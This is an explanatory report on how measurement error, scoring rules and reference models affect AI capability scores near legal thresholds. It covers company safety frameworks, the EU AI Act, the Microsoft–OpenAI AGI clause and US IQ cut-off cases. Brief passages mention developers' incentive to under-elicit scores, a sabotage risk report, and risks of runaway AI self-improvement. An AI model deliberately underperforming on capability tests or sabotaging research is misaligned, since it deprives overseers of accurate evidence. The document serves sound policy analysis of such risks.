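The budget below does the same for an imaginary model that scores 76 against a legal line of 80. The composite has ten domains with 100 questions each, and the score comes from one run with one harness and one AI marker. The budget is illustrative, and several of its sizes are assumptions.

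The formula for right-or-wrong answers gives a combined error of 1.35 points from the choice of questions and from reruns. Zhou and colleagues' median result for programming problems implies that about three-quarters of the combined variance comes from the choice of questions.

The harness figure starts from the 9.5-point change in Claude Opus 4.5's score on SWE-bench Pro. Two scores that far apart suggest a standard deviation of about 6.7 points between harnesses. The budget assumes that a harness shifts the scores in three of the ten domains by that much in the same direction.

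The marking figure comes from Anand (2026). *Ask Which, Not How Good* analysed 350,000 judgments by nine AI judges on a scale from 0 to 5. The judges disagreed about which models deserved higher marks, and adding questions did not reduce the effect of relying on one judge. Converted to a 100-point scale, the results imply that one judge's bias for or against a model has a standard deviation of about 3 to 8 points, depending on the test. The budget uses 5 points and assumes that the same marker judges three domains.

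| Source | Standard error (points) | Basis for the size | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reruns | 0.7 | Published split, applied to 1,000 questions | More runs |
| Question sampling | 1.2 | Published split, applied to 1,000 questions | More questions |
| Harness | 2.0 | Published gap for one model; effect on three domains assumed | More harnesses, or a rule that names one |
| Marking | 1.5 | Chosen from a published range; effect on three domains assumed | More markers or a better marking scheme |
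| **Total of the rows above** | **2.9** | Assumes that the four sources are independent | |
| Elicitation | 0 to 5.1 too low | Average gain on five AISI tests; assumed to apply to the whole composite | More effort, or a rule that sets the effort |

The 95% interval runs from 73.4 to 78.6 when it counts only uncertainty from reruns and questions, and the model seems safely below the threshold. Adding uncertainty from the harness and the marker widens the interval to 70.4–81.6, which includes the threshold. Elicitation has its own row because weak testing mostly lowers a score. If better testing could add up to 5.1 points, the top of the range rises to 86.7 and the bottom stays at 70.4. This wider range is not a 95% confidence interval, because nobody knows how likely each size of shortfall is.

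The figure in the marking row may be too small. Anand compared models with one another, so a judge who was equally strict with all of them did not bias the comparison. That strictness does matter when a score is compared with a fixed threshold. Human raters also vary in strictness. In *L2-Bench* (2026), differences in severity accounted for 27% to 33% of the variance in language-teaching practitioners' ratings of benchmark items.

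However, Anand's judges all used a simple marking scheme, and one of the nine was deliberately weak. Giving the judges a benchmark's own instructions, scale and reference answers cut the number of judges needed for a reliable ranking from 18 to 3. A better marking scheme could therefore reduce the figure in this row a lot at no extra cost per answer.

Epoch AI's charts show one standard error on each side of a score, a range that contains the true score only about 68% of the time. A regulator who wants a 95% interval would have to nearly double the width of the bar, then account for any errors it leaves out.

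### Where more testing helps

In this budget, unlimited questions and reruns would lower the total standard error only from 2.9 points to 2.5. Using three markers instead of one would lower it to 2.6, about the same reduction as using five times as many questions. If the law named one harness, the total would fall to 2.0, but the score would describe the model's ability only with that harness.

The share of uncertainty from each source could be very different for another composite. Messing analysed answers from four models on AILuminate, a safety test that uses AI judges, and found that differences involving the judges accounted for 73% of the variance in the average score. Prompt wording on its own accounted for less than 0.5%. On MMLU, which is scored against an answer key, the questions accounted for about 80% of the variance and prompt effects for 2.7%.

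A tester can find out which case applies by running a small pilot with several prompts and markers. For the safety test, Messing projected that, compared with one judge and one prompt, three judges and three prompts would halve the standard error at nine times the cost. Using five prompts and repeating everything eight times would cost 120 times as much and reduce the error by only another 5%.

Averaging can reduce only some of the differences between scores. Messing treats prompts as a sample from many equally acceptable wordings, so averaging over more of them brings the result closer to the true score. The temperature, the judge model and the scoring method are deliberate choices rather than errors, so Messing recommends reporting how the result changes under each option.

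A law involves other choices of this kind, including whether saved notes count as memory. Suppose a model scores 74 if saved notes don't count and 82 if they do. Reporting its score as "78, plus or minus 4" would be misleading, because the disagreement is about what to measure, and more testing wouldn't bring the two figures closer. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) argues that a result describes a model only together with the test version, the protocol, the computing budget, the scoring procedure and the date. If a statute doesn't specify one of these, the tester has to choose it.

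### The same scores, 58% and 24%

The rule for combining domain scores is another such choice, and it can matter more than every row of the budget. Hendrycks and colleagues simply add the domain scores. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every domain, and proposes a rule that penalises gaps. It uses the *generalised mean*:

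M(p) = ((x₁^p + x₂^p + … + x₁₀^p)/10)^(1/p)

Each x is the share of full marks in one domain, and p controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. At p = 1 the formula gives the plain average. At p = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which one very low score can pull down almost to zero. The formula is undefined at p = 0, so Fourati uses the geometric mean there, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. The final score is the average of M(p) from p = −1 to p = 1.

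Fourati applied this to the first published scores for GPT-5, which totalled 58. The generalised mean is 58% at p = 1, 50% at p = 0.5, 16% at p = 0, and nearly zero at p = −0.5 and below. The average over the range of p is 24%. The same calculation reduces GPT-4's 27% to 7%.

Fourati's formula does fix the problem that Hendrycks and colleagues warned about. A system with full marks in nine domains and zero in long-term memory storage has a plain average of 90%, but it would score about 38% under the formula. A system with 9 points in every domain would score 90% by either method.

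But the penalty also magnifies some measurement errors. A plain sum gives a one-point error the same weight in every domain, while under Fourati's rule an error in the weakest domain can outweigh all the others. GPT-5's only zero is in memory storage. If a marker gave it 1 point out of 10 there, the plain total would rise from 58 to 59, while the coherence-based score would roughly double, from 24% to 49%. That point could depend on whether the marker counted saved notes as part of the system.

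The composite score also depends on how zeros are treated. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces it with one-millionth of full marks. Using one-thousandth instead would raise GPT-5's geometric mean from 16% to 31%. A legislature that adopted the measure would have to write this constant into the law, even though neither one-millionth nor one-thousandth has much to do with what the model can do.

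Fourati supports the lower figure by pointing out that versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. This is weak support because a different test would have given a different number.

For models without such gaps, the combining rule makes little difference. Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) compared three averages in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, a study for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's research service. On their ability scale, GPT-4o scored 3.90 with the arithmetic mean, 3.87 with the geometric mean and 3.84 with the harmonic mean. They recommend the arithmetic mean because it is the simplest. A threshold of 3.85 would still separate the harmonic result from the other two, and they acknowledge that small changes near a threshold are hard to deal with whichever average the regulator uses.

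### A European proposal for a composite line

The JRC also published the proposal by Hobbhahn and colleagues, one of the most fully worked-out examples of a composite bright line. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. A model can qualify as posing systemic risk by having "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose a formula for identifying these capabilities. Their study is external and does not represent the Commission's position.

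They choose the weights by *principal component analysis*, a statistical method that finds the weighted sum of several measurements on which the things measured differ most. They began with a table of 33 models' scores on four tests: MMLU-Pro, GPQA-Diamond, the hardest level of a mathematics test called MATH, and HumanEval, a set of programming problems. To put the tests on a common scale, they subtracted each test's average and divided by its spread. The weighted sum that best separates the models, called the first principal component, captured 69% of the variation in the table. Written in terms of the original scores, with each score between 0 and 1, it is

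score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA-Diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

Hobbhahn and colleagues then use a reference model to set the threshold. They chose GPT-4o as an illustration, which gave a threshold of 0.99. After rescaling, each test has between 23% and 26% of the weight, so a plain average, which they offer as a simpler alternative, would rank the models in much the same way.

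The study gives no confidence interval for any model's score or for the line. In the robustness annex, Hobbhahn and colleagues add random noise to the test scores, but they check only whether the models stay in roughly the same order. With noise of 2.5 percentage points, the new ranking agreed with the old one at 0.97, where 1 means identical. The ranking also changed little when they left out one test, or most of the models used to calculate the weights. They call the approach "clearly sufficiently robust for all practical intents and purposes", although they describe the analysis in the annex as preliminary.

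Models near the line could still cross it. Mistral Large scored 0.94, just below GPT-4o. Noise of 2.5 points on each test gives the composite a standard error of 0.13 under the study's formula, so Mistral Large would cross a fixed line at 0.99 about 35% of the time. Four more correct answers out of the 198 on GPQA-Diamond would also have put it across.

At GPT-4o's score of 44% on GPQA-Diamond, the usual formula gives a standard error of 3.5 points for a single run, which is more than the 2.5 points of noise that Hobbhahn and colleagues describe as a large disturbance. The proposed procedure averages three runs, which removes some of that error but none of the part that comes from having only 198 questions.

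The study also shows that a testing failure can shift a score by more than any error bar based on chance. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, came third from last with −2.66 because it kept running out of tokens before answering. DeepSeek-V3, from the same developer, scored 1.83, well above the line. Hobbhahn and colleagues flag the R1 result as broken and say a real version would need far more rigorous testing. They caught this failure because it was extreme. A failure that lowered a model's score by half a point would be much harder to notice and could still move the model across the line.

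To save money, the proposal would also screen out weak models early. For example, testing could stop if a model scored below 65% on MMLU-Pro, or later if it scored below 40% on GPQA-Diamond and 45% on MATH. Each cut-off is subject to measurement error. A model with a true score of 44% on GPQA-Diamond would score below 40% on about one run in eight. Because the screen can only remove models, its only possible error is to exclude one that would have reached the composite threshold.

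### When the line is a measurement too

GPT-4o's 0.99 is itself a measured score. If GPT-4o scored high by chance, the threshold would be too high for every later model. Writing the number into law would make the threshold exact for legal purposes but would not remove the measurement error.

If the question is whether a new model is really better than the reference model, the errors in both scores count. The variance of the difference between scores A and R is

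Var(A − R) = Var(A) + Var(R) − 2 × Cov(A, R)

The last term, the covariance, measures how much the two scores rise and fall together. It is zero if the models answer different questions, so two scores with standard errors of 2 points each have a difference with a standard error of 2.8 points. If the models answer the same questions, an unusually hard set lowers both scores, which makes the covariance positive and the standard error of the difference smaller.

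Suppose a new model gets 770 of 1,000 questions right and the reference model gets 800 of the same questions right. If the two results are treated as unrelated, the gap is 3 points, plus or minus 3.6, so the new model could be the better one. Now suppose a question-by-question comparison shows 105 questions that only the reference model got right and 75 that only the new model got right. The models had the same result on the other 820, so those questions don't help show which is better. The gap is still 3 points, but the margin of error falls to 2.6, and the new model is probably below the line.

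In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) estimated the gain for HumanEval, which has only 164 questions. With separate question sets, two models that get about half the questions right must differ by about 11 points before chance is an unlikely explanation. Giving both models the same questions lowers this to 8 points, and averaging many answers to each question lowers it to between 2 and 4. Repetition helps more here than in Zhou and colleagues' results for single scores because the difficulty of the questions largely cancels, so run-to-run variation makes up more of the remaining uncertainty.

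A regulator could therefore retest the reference model alongside each new one, with the same questions, harness and markers. This would cancel errors that affect both models equally, including a marker's general strictness, but not errors that affect only one. For example, comparing DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-4o on the same questions would not have stopped R1 from running out of tokens. The method also works only while someone can run the reference model, so a regulator would need guaranteed access to it.

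Markers could compare the two models' answers directly instead of scoring each separately. Anand found that this almost eliminated the judges' disagreements about which models were better, so that one judge was enough. But the judges favoured whichever answer they saw first, which raised its win rate by 8.6 percentage points, so the judge has to see each pair in both orders.

The choice of reference model can matter far more than any of these errors. Nine of the 33 models in Hobbhahn and colleagues' table, including GPT-4o itself, score at least as high as GPT-4o. With o1-preview as the reference, the line would be at 2.79 and only two models would reach it. Hobbhahn and colleagues leave that choice to the regulator and recommend reviewing the tests and the line every six months. When the tests change, old and new scores are not comparable unless the regulator links them, for example by running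 some models on both sets of tests.

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the Epoch Capabilities Index estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together, so it can compare models that took different tests. It also carries uncertainty through to the result. But a statistical method like this can account only for errors that leave some trace in its data. A harness that lowered every model's score, for example, would make the benchmark look harder.

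A line based on human performance also has sampling error, because it depends on which people took the test. *Watson & Holmes* compared GPT-5 with five people. The best estimate put GPT-5 at the 98th percentile of human performance, with 95% confidence that it was at the 86th percentile or higher. The small number of people and the small number of questions contributed about equally to that uncertainty, and variation between reruns contributed less. If a law set its line at the 90th percentile, GPT-5 would be above it on the best estimate but could still be below it, and more reruns would do little to settle which.

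## What have AI companies and regulators done when a test result was too uncertain to call?

AI companies already decide uncertain cases under rules they wrote themselves. Several have a safety framework, a policy that requires stricter precautions once a model reaches a certain level of ability. Most of these levels are described in words rather than numbers. For example, a model reaches one such level if it could significantly help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. No single score is enough to determine that, so the company has to weigh many results and decide.

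### Anthropic and Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), before it had determined whether the model needed them. Its Responsible Scaling Policy required these safeguards if a model reached a capability threshold, or if Anthropic had not established that the model was sufficiently far below it.

The threshold concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, told TIME that in internal tests Opus 4 was more effective than earlier models at advising novices on producing biological weapons. This result showed that Opus 4 was closer to the threshold, but not whether it had crossed it.

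More testing has not removed this kind of doubt. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high. The company also supported a large trial involving real laboratory work, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available before they finish.

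Anthropic itself made the decision about Opus 4, and its announcement doesn't name the people responsible. The safeguards included software that checks questions and answers for weapons-related content, which added moderate computing costs and sometimes blocked legitimate questions. Anthropic also put in place more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model's weights. It didn't give a total cost but later called the cost to the company reasonable.

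Two things made caution easier for Anthropic. It had started preparing the safeguards before it had a model that might need them, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). The decision was also provisional, so Anthropic could sell Opus 4 with the safeguards in place and relax them if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

### OpenAI and ChatGPT agent

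In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety report published with the product, defines "High" capability in biology as being able to meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this, but treated it as High as a precaution.

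The test results were mixed:

| Test | ChatGPT agent's result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 350 virology troubleshooting questions | No better than earlier models | Above the human average of 40% |
| 108 questions on faulty laboratory procedures | Best of the models tested | Below the median expert's 42% |
| Questions on practical knowledge that is rarely written down | Above 63%, a strong individual expert's score | Below the 80% that experts reached by consensus |
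| 10 very hard biology questions | 4 correct | OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5 |

Small changes in method could alter these comparisons. OpenAI had previously reported that o3 scored 43% on the laboratory procedures, just above the median expert. After OpenAI did more to remove the effect of leaked answers, o3's score fell below the median expert's.

The result on the ten hard questions is weak evidence of a general improvement. SecureBio, the outside group that ran the test, chose questions that o3 usually got wrong and that depended on searching the literature, which the agent was built to do. On two of SecureBio's other tests, the agent did worse than o3, apparently because the product changed during testing and began answering after a single short step.

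Seven experts also spent three to five hours each with a version of the agent that did not refuse dangerous requests. On average, they rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10, but they found that it gave wrong details that could make a fairly experienced person lose months of work.

OpenAI acknowledged that its confidence intervals might be too narrow because they left out some of the item-sampling error. It also treated its scores as lower bounds. Both were reasons to distrust a result slightly below the threshold.

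OpenAI justified its decision by pointing to the trend across models. Its earlier models were already close to the High threshold, and several small improvements could together move a model past it. If OpenAI had required clear evidence of a large jump at each release, it might never have noticed that a model had crossed the threshold.

OpenAI made the decision itself and then had to add the extra safeguards that the High level required. Its argument for releasing the product then depended on how well those safeguards worked, because it could no longer rely on the agent being unable to help.

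### Precaution becomes routine

OpenAI used the same reasoning for gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model in the GPT-5 family. In August 2026, it treated new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna as High in both biology and cybersecurity.

Anthropic still treats its models as having crossed the lower biology threshold without being sure that they have. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports scores of 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, both above the 0.80 mark beyond which Anthropic regards a score as notable. On a set of questions about virology images, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, compared with an expert average of 0.221. But on a test of evading the checks that companies make before they manufacture DNA, it met every criterion for only one of ten pathogens. Anthropic concluded that the model "may cross" the threshold.

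Updating the test software also reversed the order of two earlier models on the image questions. Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55, while Claude Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59. Anthropic considers these differences too small to matter, and they were too small to affect its decision. If a statute had set the threshold at 0.57, the update would have moved Claude Opus 5 below it and Claude Mythos 5 above it.

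Whether a model has crossed the threshold matters less once the safeguards are in place. Anthropic says it may then spend less time discussing the question.

A model crosses a higher threshold, for new biological or chemical weapons, if it can replace the rare experts a well-funded team would otherwise need. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 fell short. The human evidence was hard to interpret because a few graders disagreed widely. Two chemistry experts rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable expert's, while a third gave it 0 out of 4. In another exercise, graders couldn't reliably distinguish general biologists' plans from specialists' plans when both groups used the model.

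Despite its finding, Anthropic restricted access to some advanced biology features, as it had for Mythos 5. The restrictions apply to Fable 5.1, the public version, while vetted users get Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also kept what it called a "wider safety margin" in Fable's cybersecurity filters, knowing they would block some harmless work. These decisions add caution where a judgment is doubtful, but they are not guard bands in the statistical sense because they are not based on a measured error.

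### A threshold for AI research

AI's ability to speed up AI research is harder to test than its knowledge of virology. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold it then used for this ability (Anthropic 2026). But it said that confidently ruling out that a model had crossed it was getting harder and required judgments "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic kept the classification and, because of this doubt, also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. It would have had to prepare some form of that report if the model had crossed the threshold.

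Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, gives two ways to cross the current threshold. One is that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has three parts:

- Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant AI help, and at twice the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
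- It is plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.
- Continuing the trend seems likely to produce even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one year. In Anthropic's example, effective computing, a measure that combines more computing power with better algorithms, normally grows ninefold each year. At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) each year.

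In September Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed this threshold. The company had not seen a sustained doubling that it could attribute to AI, and it thought the model was far from replacing its researchers, especially senior ones.

Using extensive private data from Anthropic, METR estimated in November that the company's pace of progress had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the estimate used March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline and had an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times. The interval includes values below and above Anthropic's factor of two. In Anthropic's example, it would correspond to annual increases of about 17-fold to 729-fold. However, METR's comparison may not match the policy's, because AI may already have been speeding up research during the baseline period.

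METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but METR considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company seems to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Cotra works at METR but was not involved in the assessment and was giving a personal opinion. Cotra also quotes a securities filing in which Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

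Outsiders can't easily settle the disagreement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the public version omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, which Anthropic removed to avoid helping other developers. METR and Anthropic's researchers had seen that evidence and were still very uncertain how to interpret it. In a dispute over a published test, another laboratory could at least run the same questions.

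### What happened to the safety margin?

The first version of Anthropic's policy called for a sixfold buffer, measured in the scale of training, between a tested model and a dangerous threshold, so that tests would give a warning well before a model could cross it. Anthropic found that tests in one area had not been designed to establish this buffer, and that its methods couldn't predict one with confidence. It removed the number in October 2024, explaining that the science of testing was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be.

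In its place, Anthropic required a positive argument that a model was sufficiently far from the threshold. This rule, which was in force when Anthropic released Opus 4, kept a margin but did not fix its size. People who wanted to use the lower safeguards had to resolve any doubt about whether the model was far enough away.

The 2026 policy requires strong arguments for safety, but it doesn't list the tests that will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Its AI research threshold counts as crossed "if we determine" that the conditions hold. On its face, this reverses the effect of an unclear result, which required stricter safeguards under the earlier rule but now leaves the model below the threshold. Anthropic can still take precautions voluntarily. The link between AI and the acceleration is the only condition that has to be plausible rather than established.

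Anthropic also changed the definition in July, clarifying that it would not count the threshold as crossed if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if it was dramatically faster than it would have been without AI. It reasoned that the threshold should identify the start of runaway self-improvement, and that steady progress might simply continue. The new definition may well describe that danger better, but Anthropic could make the change while its models were near the threshold because it writes the policy and judges its own results.

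Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the Responsible Scaling Policy, make the final decision on each risk report. Outside reviewers can disagree publicly but can't overrule them. The policy requires an outside review if Anthropic finds that a model has crossed the AI research threshold and publishes a heavily redacted report.

Anthropic has also changed what it commits to do when a model crosses a threshold. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company originally committed to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before the next level. Under the current policy, it commits to a delay only in certain competitive situations, such as when it has a clear lead or its competitors have strong protections. Anthropic says it may also pause in other cases, but an uncertain score does not require it to.

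### The European Union assigns the burden of proof

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission the final decision on whether a general-purpose model belongs in the stricter "systemic risk" category. Under Article 51, as adopted in 2024, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and so to belong in the category, if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The Commission can also place a model in the category on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientific experts.

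Under Article 52, a provider whose model passes 10^25 operations bears the burden of showing that the model does not pose systemic risks. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing that threshold, or of learning that it will. In the notification, the provider may argue that, exceptionally, the model does not pose systemic risks because of its particular characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficiently supported, it rejects them and the model stays in the stricter category.

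For a model below 10^25, the Commission must show that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact, using criteria such as its size, training data, test results and number of users. The provider can later ask the Commission to reconsider its decision, but must wait at least six months and give new, detailed and objective reasons.

Suppose a provider trains a model with 2 × 10^25 operations and it does poorly on capability tests. The provider can use the low scores to argue for an exemption, but the Commission has good reason to ask how hard the testers tried. If the tests don't settle the matter, the presumption still applies. A model with the same inconclusive scores but only 8 × 10^24 operations would stay outside the category unless the Commission acted.

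Article 51 makes no allowance for error in the count of operations, although the error range of a developer's estimate could include the threshold. This would probably happen more often with the composite that Hobbhahn and colleagues proposed.

### Microsoft, OpenAI and the panel of experts

Microsoft and OpenAI had a large commercial interest in deciding when a model counted as AGI, because their agreement had long tied some of Microsoft's rights to that point. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) cites a report by The Information that a 2023 version of the agreement defined AGI as the point when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This threshold was numerical, but a profit forecast is an imprecise measure of a system's intelligence.

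In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). The announcement didn't name the experts, a test or a standard of proof. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods would end then or in 2030, whichever came first.

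OpenAI therefore had a reason to declare AGI early, whereas a developer under a law that restricts AGI would want to avoid declaring it. The panel protected Microsoft from a premature declaration. If the experts couldn't agree, the existing payments and rights would continue. But the announcement described no way for the panel to act unless OpenAI made a declaration. A regulator couldn't copy the arrangement directly, because a developer facing a ban would not declare AGI.

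OpenAI and Microsoft changed their deal again in April 2026. OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, subject to a total cap, and would be "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft would keep a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but it would no longer be exclusive. Willison and The Verge concluded that the AGI clause no longer applied.

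The payments clearly do not depend on the panel. It is less certain that nothing else does, since the April announcement mentions neither the panel nor Microsoft's separate rights to research methods. As far as the published terms show, the companies replaced most of a disputed capability threshold with dates and a spending cap, which are easy to verify. OpenAI's president spoke of "the AGI era" five months later, but this had no effect on the revenue payments.

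### Action, delay or discretion?

The cases differ in what happens while the answer is still in doubt:

| Case | Who decides | Effect of doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, weapons | Anthropic | Action: stricter safeguards |
| ChatGPT agent, biology | OpenAI | Action: stricter safeguards |
| Anthropic's models, AI research | Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Discretion: judged below the threshold, with extra reporting |
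| EU model above 10^25 operations | European Commission | Action: stricter category unless the provider proves its case |
| EU model below 10^25 operations | European Commission | Discretion: outside the category unless the Commission acts |
| AGI declaration under the October 2025 agreement | Expert panel | Delay: existing payments and rights continue |

The companies took precautions under uncertainty most readily when they had safeguards ready and could still release the product. If Opus 4 didn't need the safeguards, the main downsides were extra computing, security work and some blocked questions. There is no equally simple precaution for AI research. A filter can block questions about pathogens, but Anthropic can't stop a model from helping its own researchers without giving up much of the reason for using it.

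These precedents therefore support a duty to add safeguards better than they support a ban. Anthropic and OpenAI could treat a model as if it had crossed the threshold and still sell it with safeguards. Under a ban, treating a model with an uncertain result as if it had crossed the threshold would keep it off the market, and neither company's 2025 decision shows that it would accept that voluntarily.

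## How do courts treat other composite scores that fall close to a legal cut-off?

American judges have dealt with composite scores near a legal cut-off for decades. An IQ cut-off of 70 helps determine whether a state may execute a prisoner, and a hazard score of 28.50 makes a polluted site eligible for the National Priorities List. Both scores combine many smaller measurements, and prisoners, states and companies have gone to court over how to calculate or interpret them.

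### An IQ of 70

An examiner combines the results of several subtests into one IQ score. The average is 100, and 70 is two standard deviations below it. In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution forbids the execution of people with an intellectual disability, but it left the states to define the condition. Judges have since argued over the number 70 in several cases, most recently in the Supreme Court's *Hamm v. Smith* (2026).

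Florida's courts would not consider other evidence of intellectual disability unless a prisoner had an IQ score of 70 or below. The prisoner in *Hall v. Florida* (2014) had seven valid scores between 71 and 80. The Supreme Court faulted Florida for treating the score as final when experts would have considered other evidence, and for ignoring the test's standard error. States could keep 70 as a cut-off if they took that error into account, but the Court did not specify whether the interval should extend one or two standard errors on each side of the score.

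The Court did not accept that seven scores above 70 make up for the error in any one of them. If the test is flawed, or examiners give it in the same flawed way each time, repeated results can agree on a wrong number. An unsuitable harness can likewise make repeated runs of an AI model agree on a wrong score.

In *Moore v. Texas* (2017), the prisoner, Moore, had an IQ score of 74, with a margin of error that gave a range of 69 to 79. Texas's highest criminal court had concluded that his true IQ was in the upper part of that range, because he might have been depressed during the test and had a strong motive to do badly. The Supreme Court held that facts about the person could not narrow the test's margin of error. Because the range reached below 70, the Texas court had to consider how well Moore coped with everyday life.

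An AI regulator could accept the duty to look further but would struggle with the ban on considering motive. A developer near a threshold may also want a low score, and weak elicitation is one of the best reasons to think a model's true score is near or above the top of its range.

### Joseph Smith's five scores

A jury convicted Joseph Smith of murder in 1998, and an Alabama judge imposed the death penalty. To escape execution under Alabama's rules, Smith had to prove three things: an IQ of 70 or below, serious difficulties with everyday life, and that both began before the age of 18. The standard of proof is a "preponderance of the evidence", which means more likely than not. Smith had taken five IQ tests:

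| Test | Score | Range in the opinions |
|---|---|---|
| At school | 75 | None |
| At school | 74 | None |
| 1998, for the sentencing hearing | 72 | 69 to 75 |
| By Smith's expert, for the federal case | 78 | 72 to 83 |
| By Alabama's expert, for the federal case | 74 | 70 to 79 |

The three ranges are not directly comparable because the last two are 95% confidence intervals, while the range for the 72 extends only one standard error, or 3 points, to each side. A 95% interval for the 72 would run from about 66 to 78. The choice of level also matters for the final 74. Its 95% interval includes the cut-off of 70, but its 90% interval, 71 to 78, does not. A law that told courts to consider measurement error without specifying a confidence level would leave the outcome for that test open.

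A federal trial court called this a close case and found the scores inconclusive. It then considered school records, testimony from Smith's family and other psychological tests. In 2021 it found that Smith had proved an intellectual disability and set aside the death sentence.

An appeals court upheld that decision in 2023. It seemed to treat the 69 at the bottom of the range for Smith's lowest score as enough to settle the IQ requirement. The Supreme Court sent the case back in 2024 and asked whether the appeals court had applied such a rule. The appeals court replied that it had weighed all the evidence together. The Supreme Court then agreed to decide how courts should treat the combined effect of several scores. It heard arguments in December 2025 but dismissed the case on 21 May 2026 without deciding that question. The lower courts' decision stands, so Alabama cannot carry out the sentence.

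### Combining the scores

Alabama wanted courts to combine a prisoner's scores and suggested several ways to do it, though it acknowledged that there was no consensus on how or whether to combine them. None of the experts who assessed Smith had used any of these methods. For four of them, the arithmetic is simple:

| Method | Result for Smith |
|---|---|
| Median | 74 |
| Average | 74.6 |
| Overlap of the three ranges | 72 to 75 |
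| Highest score only | 78, with a range of 72 to 83 |

All of Smith's IQ scores are above 70. According to Howe's *Court to consider the role of IQ tests*, Alabama argued that his score of 78 alone should defeat his claim, because its whole 95% interval is above the cut-off.

The fifth method, a composite score, takes more work and could give a different answer. It estimates where a person would rank if everyone had taken all the tests. Suppose that k tests have the same average of 100 and the same spread, and that every pair of tests has the same correlation r. Then

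composite = 100 − D/√(k + k(k − 1)r)

where D is the total number of points by which the scores fall short of 100. Smith's five scores fall short by 127 points. If the correlation is 0.8, the composite is 100 − 127/√21, or 72.3. This is lower than the average of 74.6 because few people score so low on five tests in a row.

If each test also has an independent standard error of 3 points, the 95% interval is 69.4 to 75.2 for the composite and 72.0 to 77.2 for the average, so only the composite's interval includes 70. If the correlation is 0.9 instead, the composite is 73.5 and its interval, 70.8 to 76.3, excludes 70. These correlations are only illustrations, and a court would need the real figures for the tests. But they show that the choice of method could decide whether Smith's scores rule out a disability.

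### Arithmetic or judgment?

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed with the dismissal. All sides accepted that the Constitution does not require any single method, and Alabama had not asked the lower courts to use one. Sotomayor thought courts should consider each score with its margin of error and then weigh all the scores alongside expert opinion and evidence of daily life, as clinicians do. She also saw little sign that courts needed more guidance. Smith's lawyers had found only 43 cases since *Hall* in which courts evaluated several IQ scores.

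Justice Samuel Alito wrote the main dissent. Justice Clarence Thomas joined all of it, and Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Neil Gorsuch joined most of it. Alito would let courts use any reasonably sound method and describes three: a composite, the median (if all the 95% intervals overlap), and an expert's judgment about where the scores cluster. He would let a court reject a claim solely because a sound method puts the prisoner's IQ above 70. Thomas also wrote separately to argue that the Court should overrule *Atkins*.

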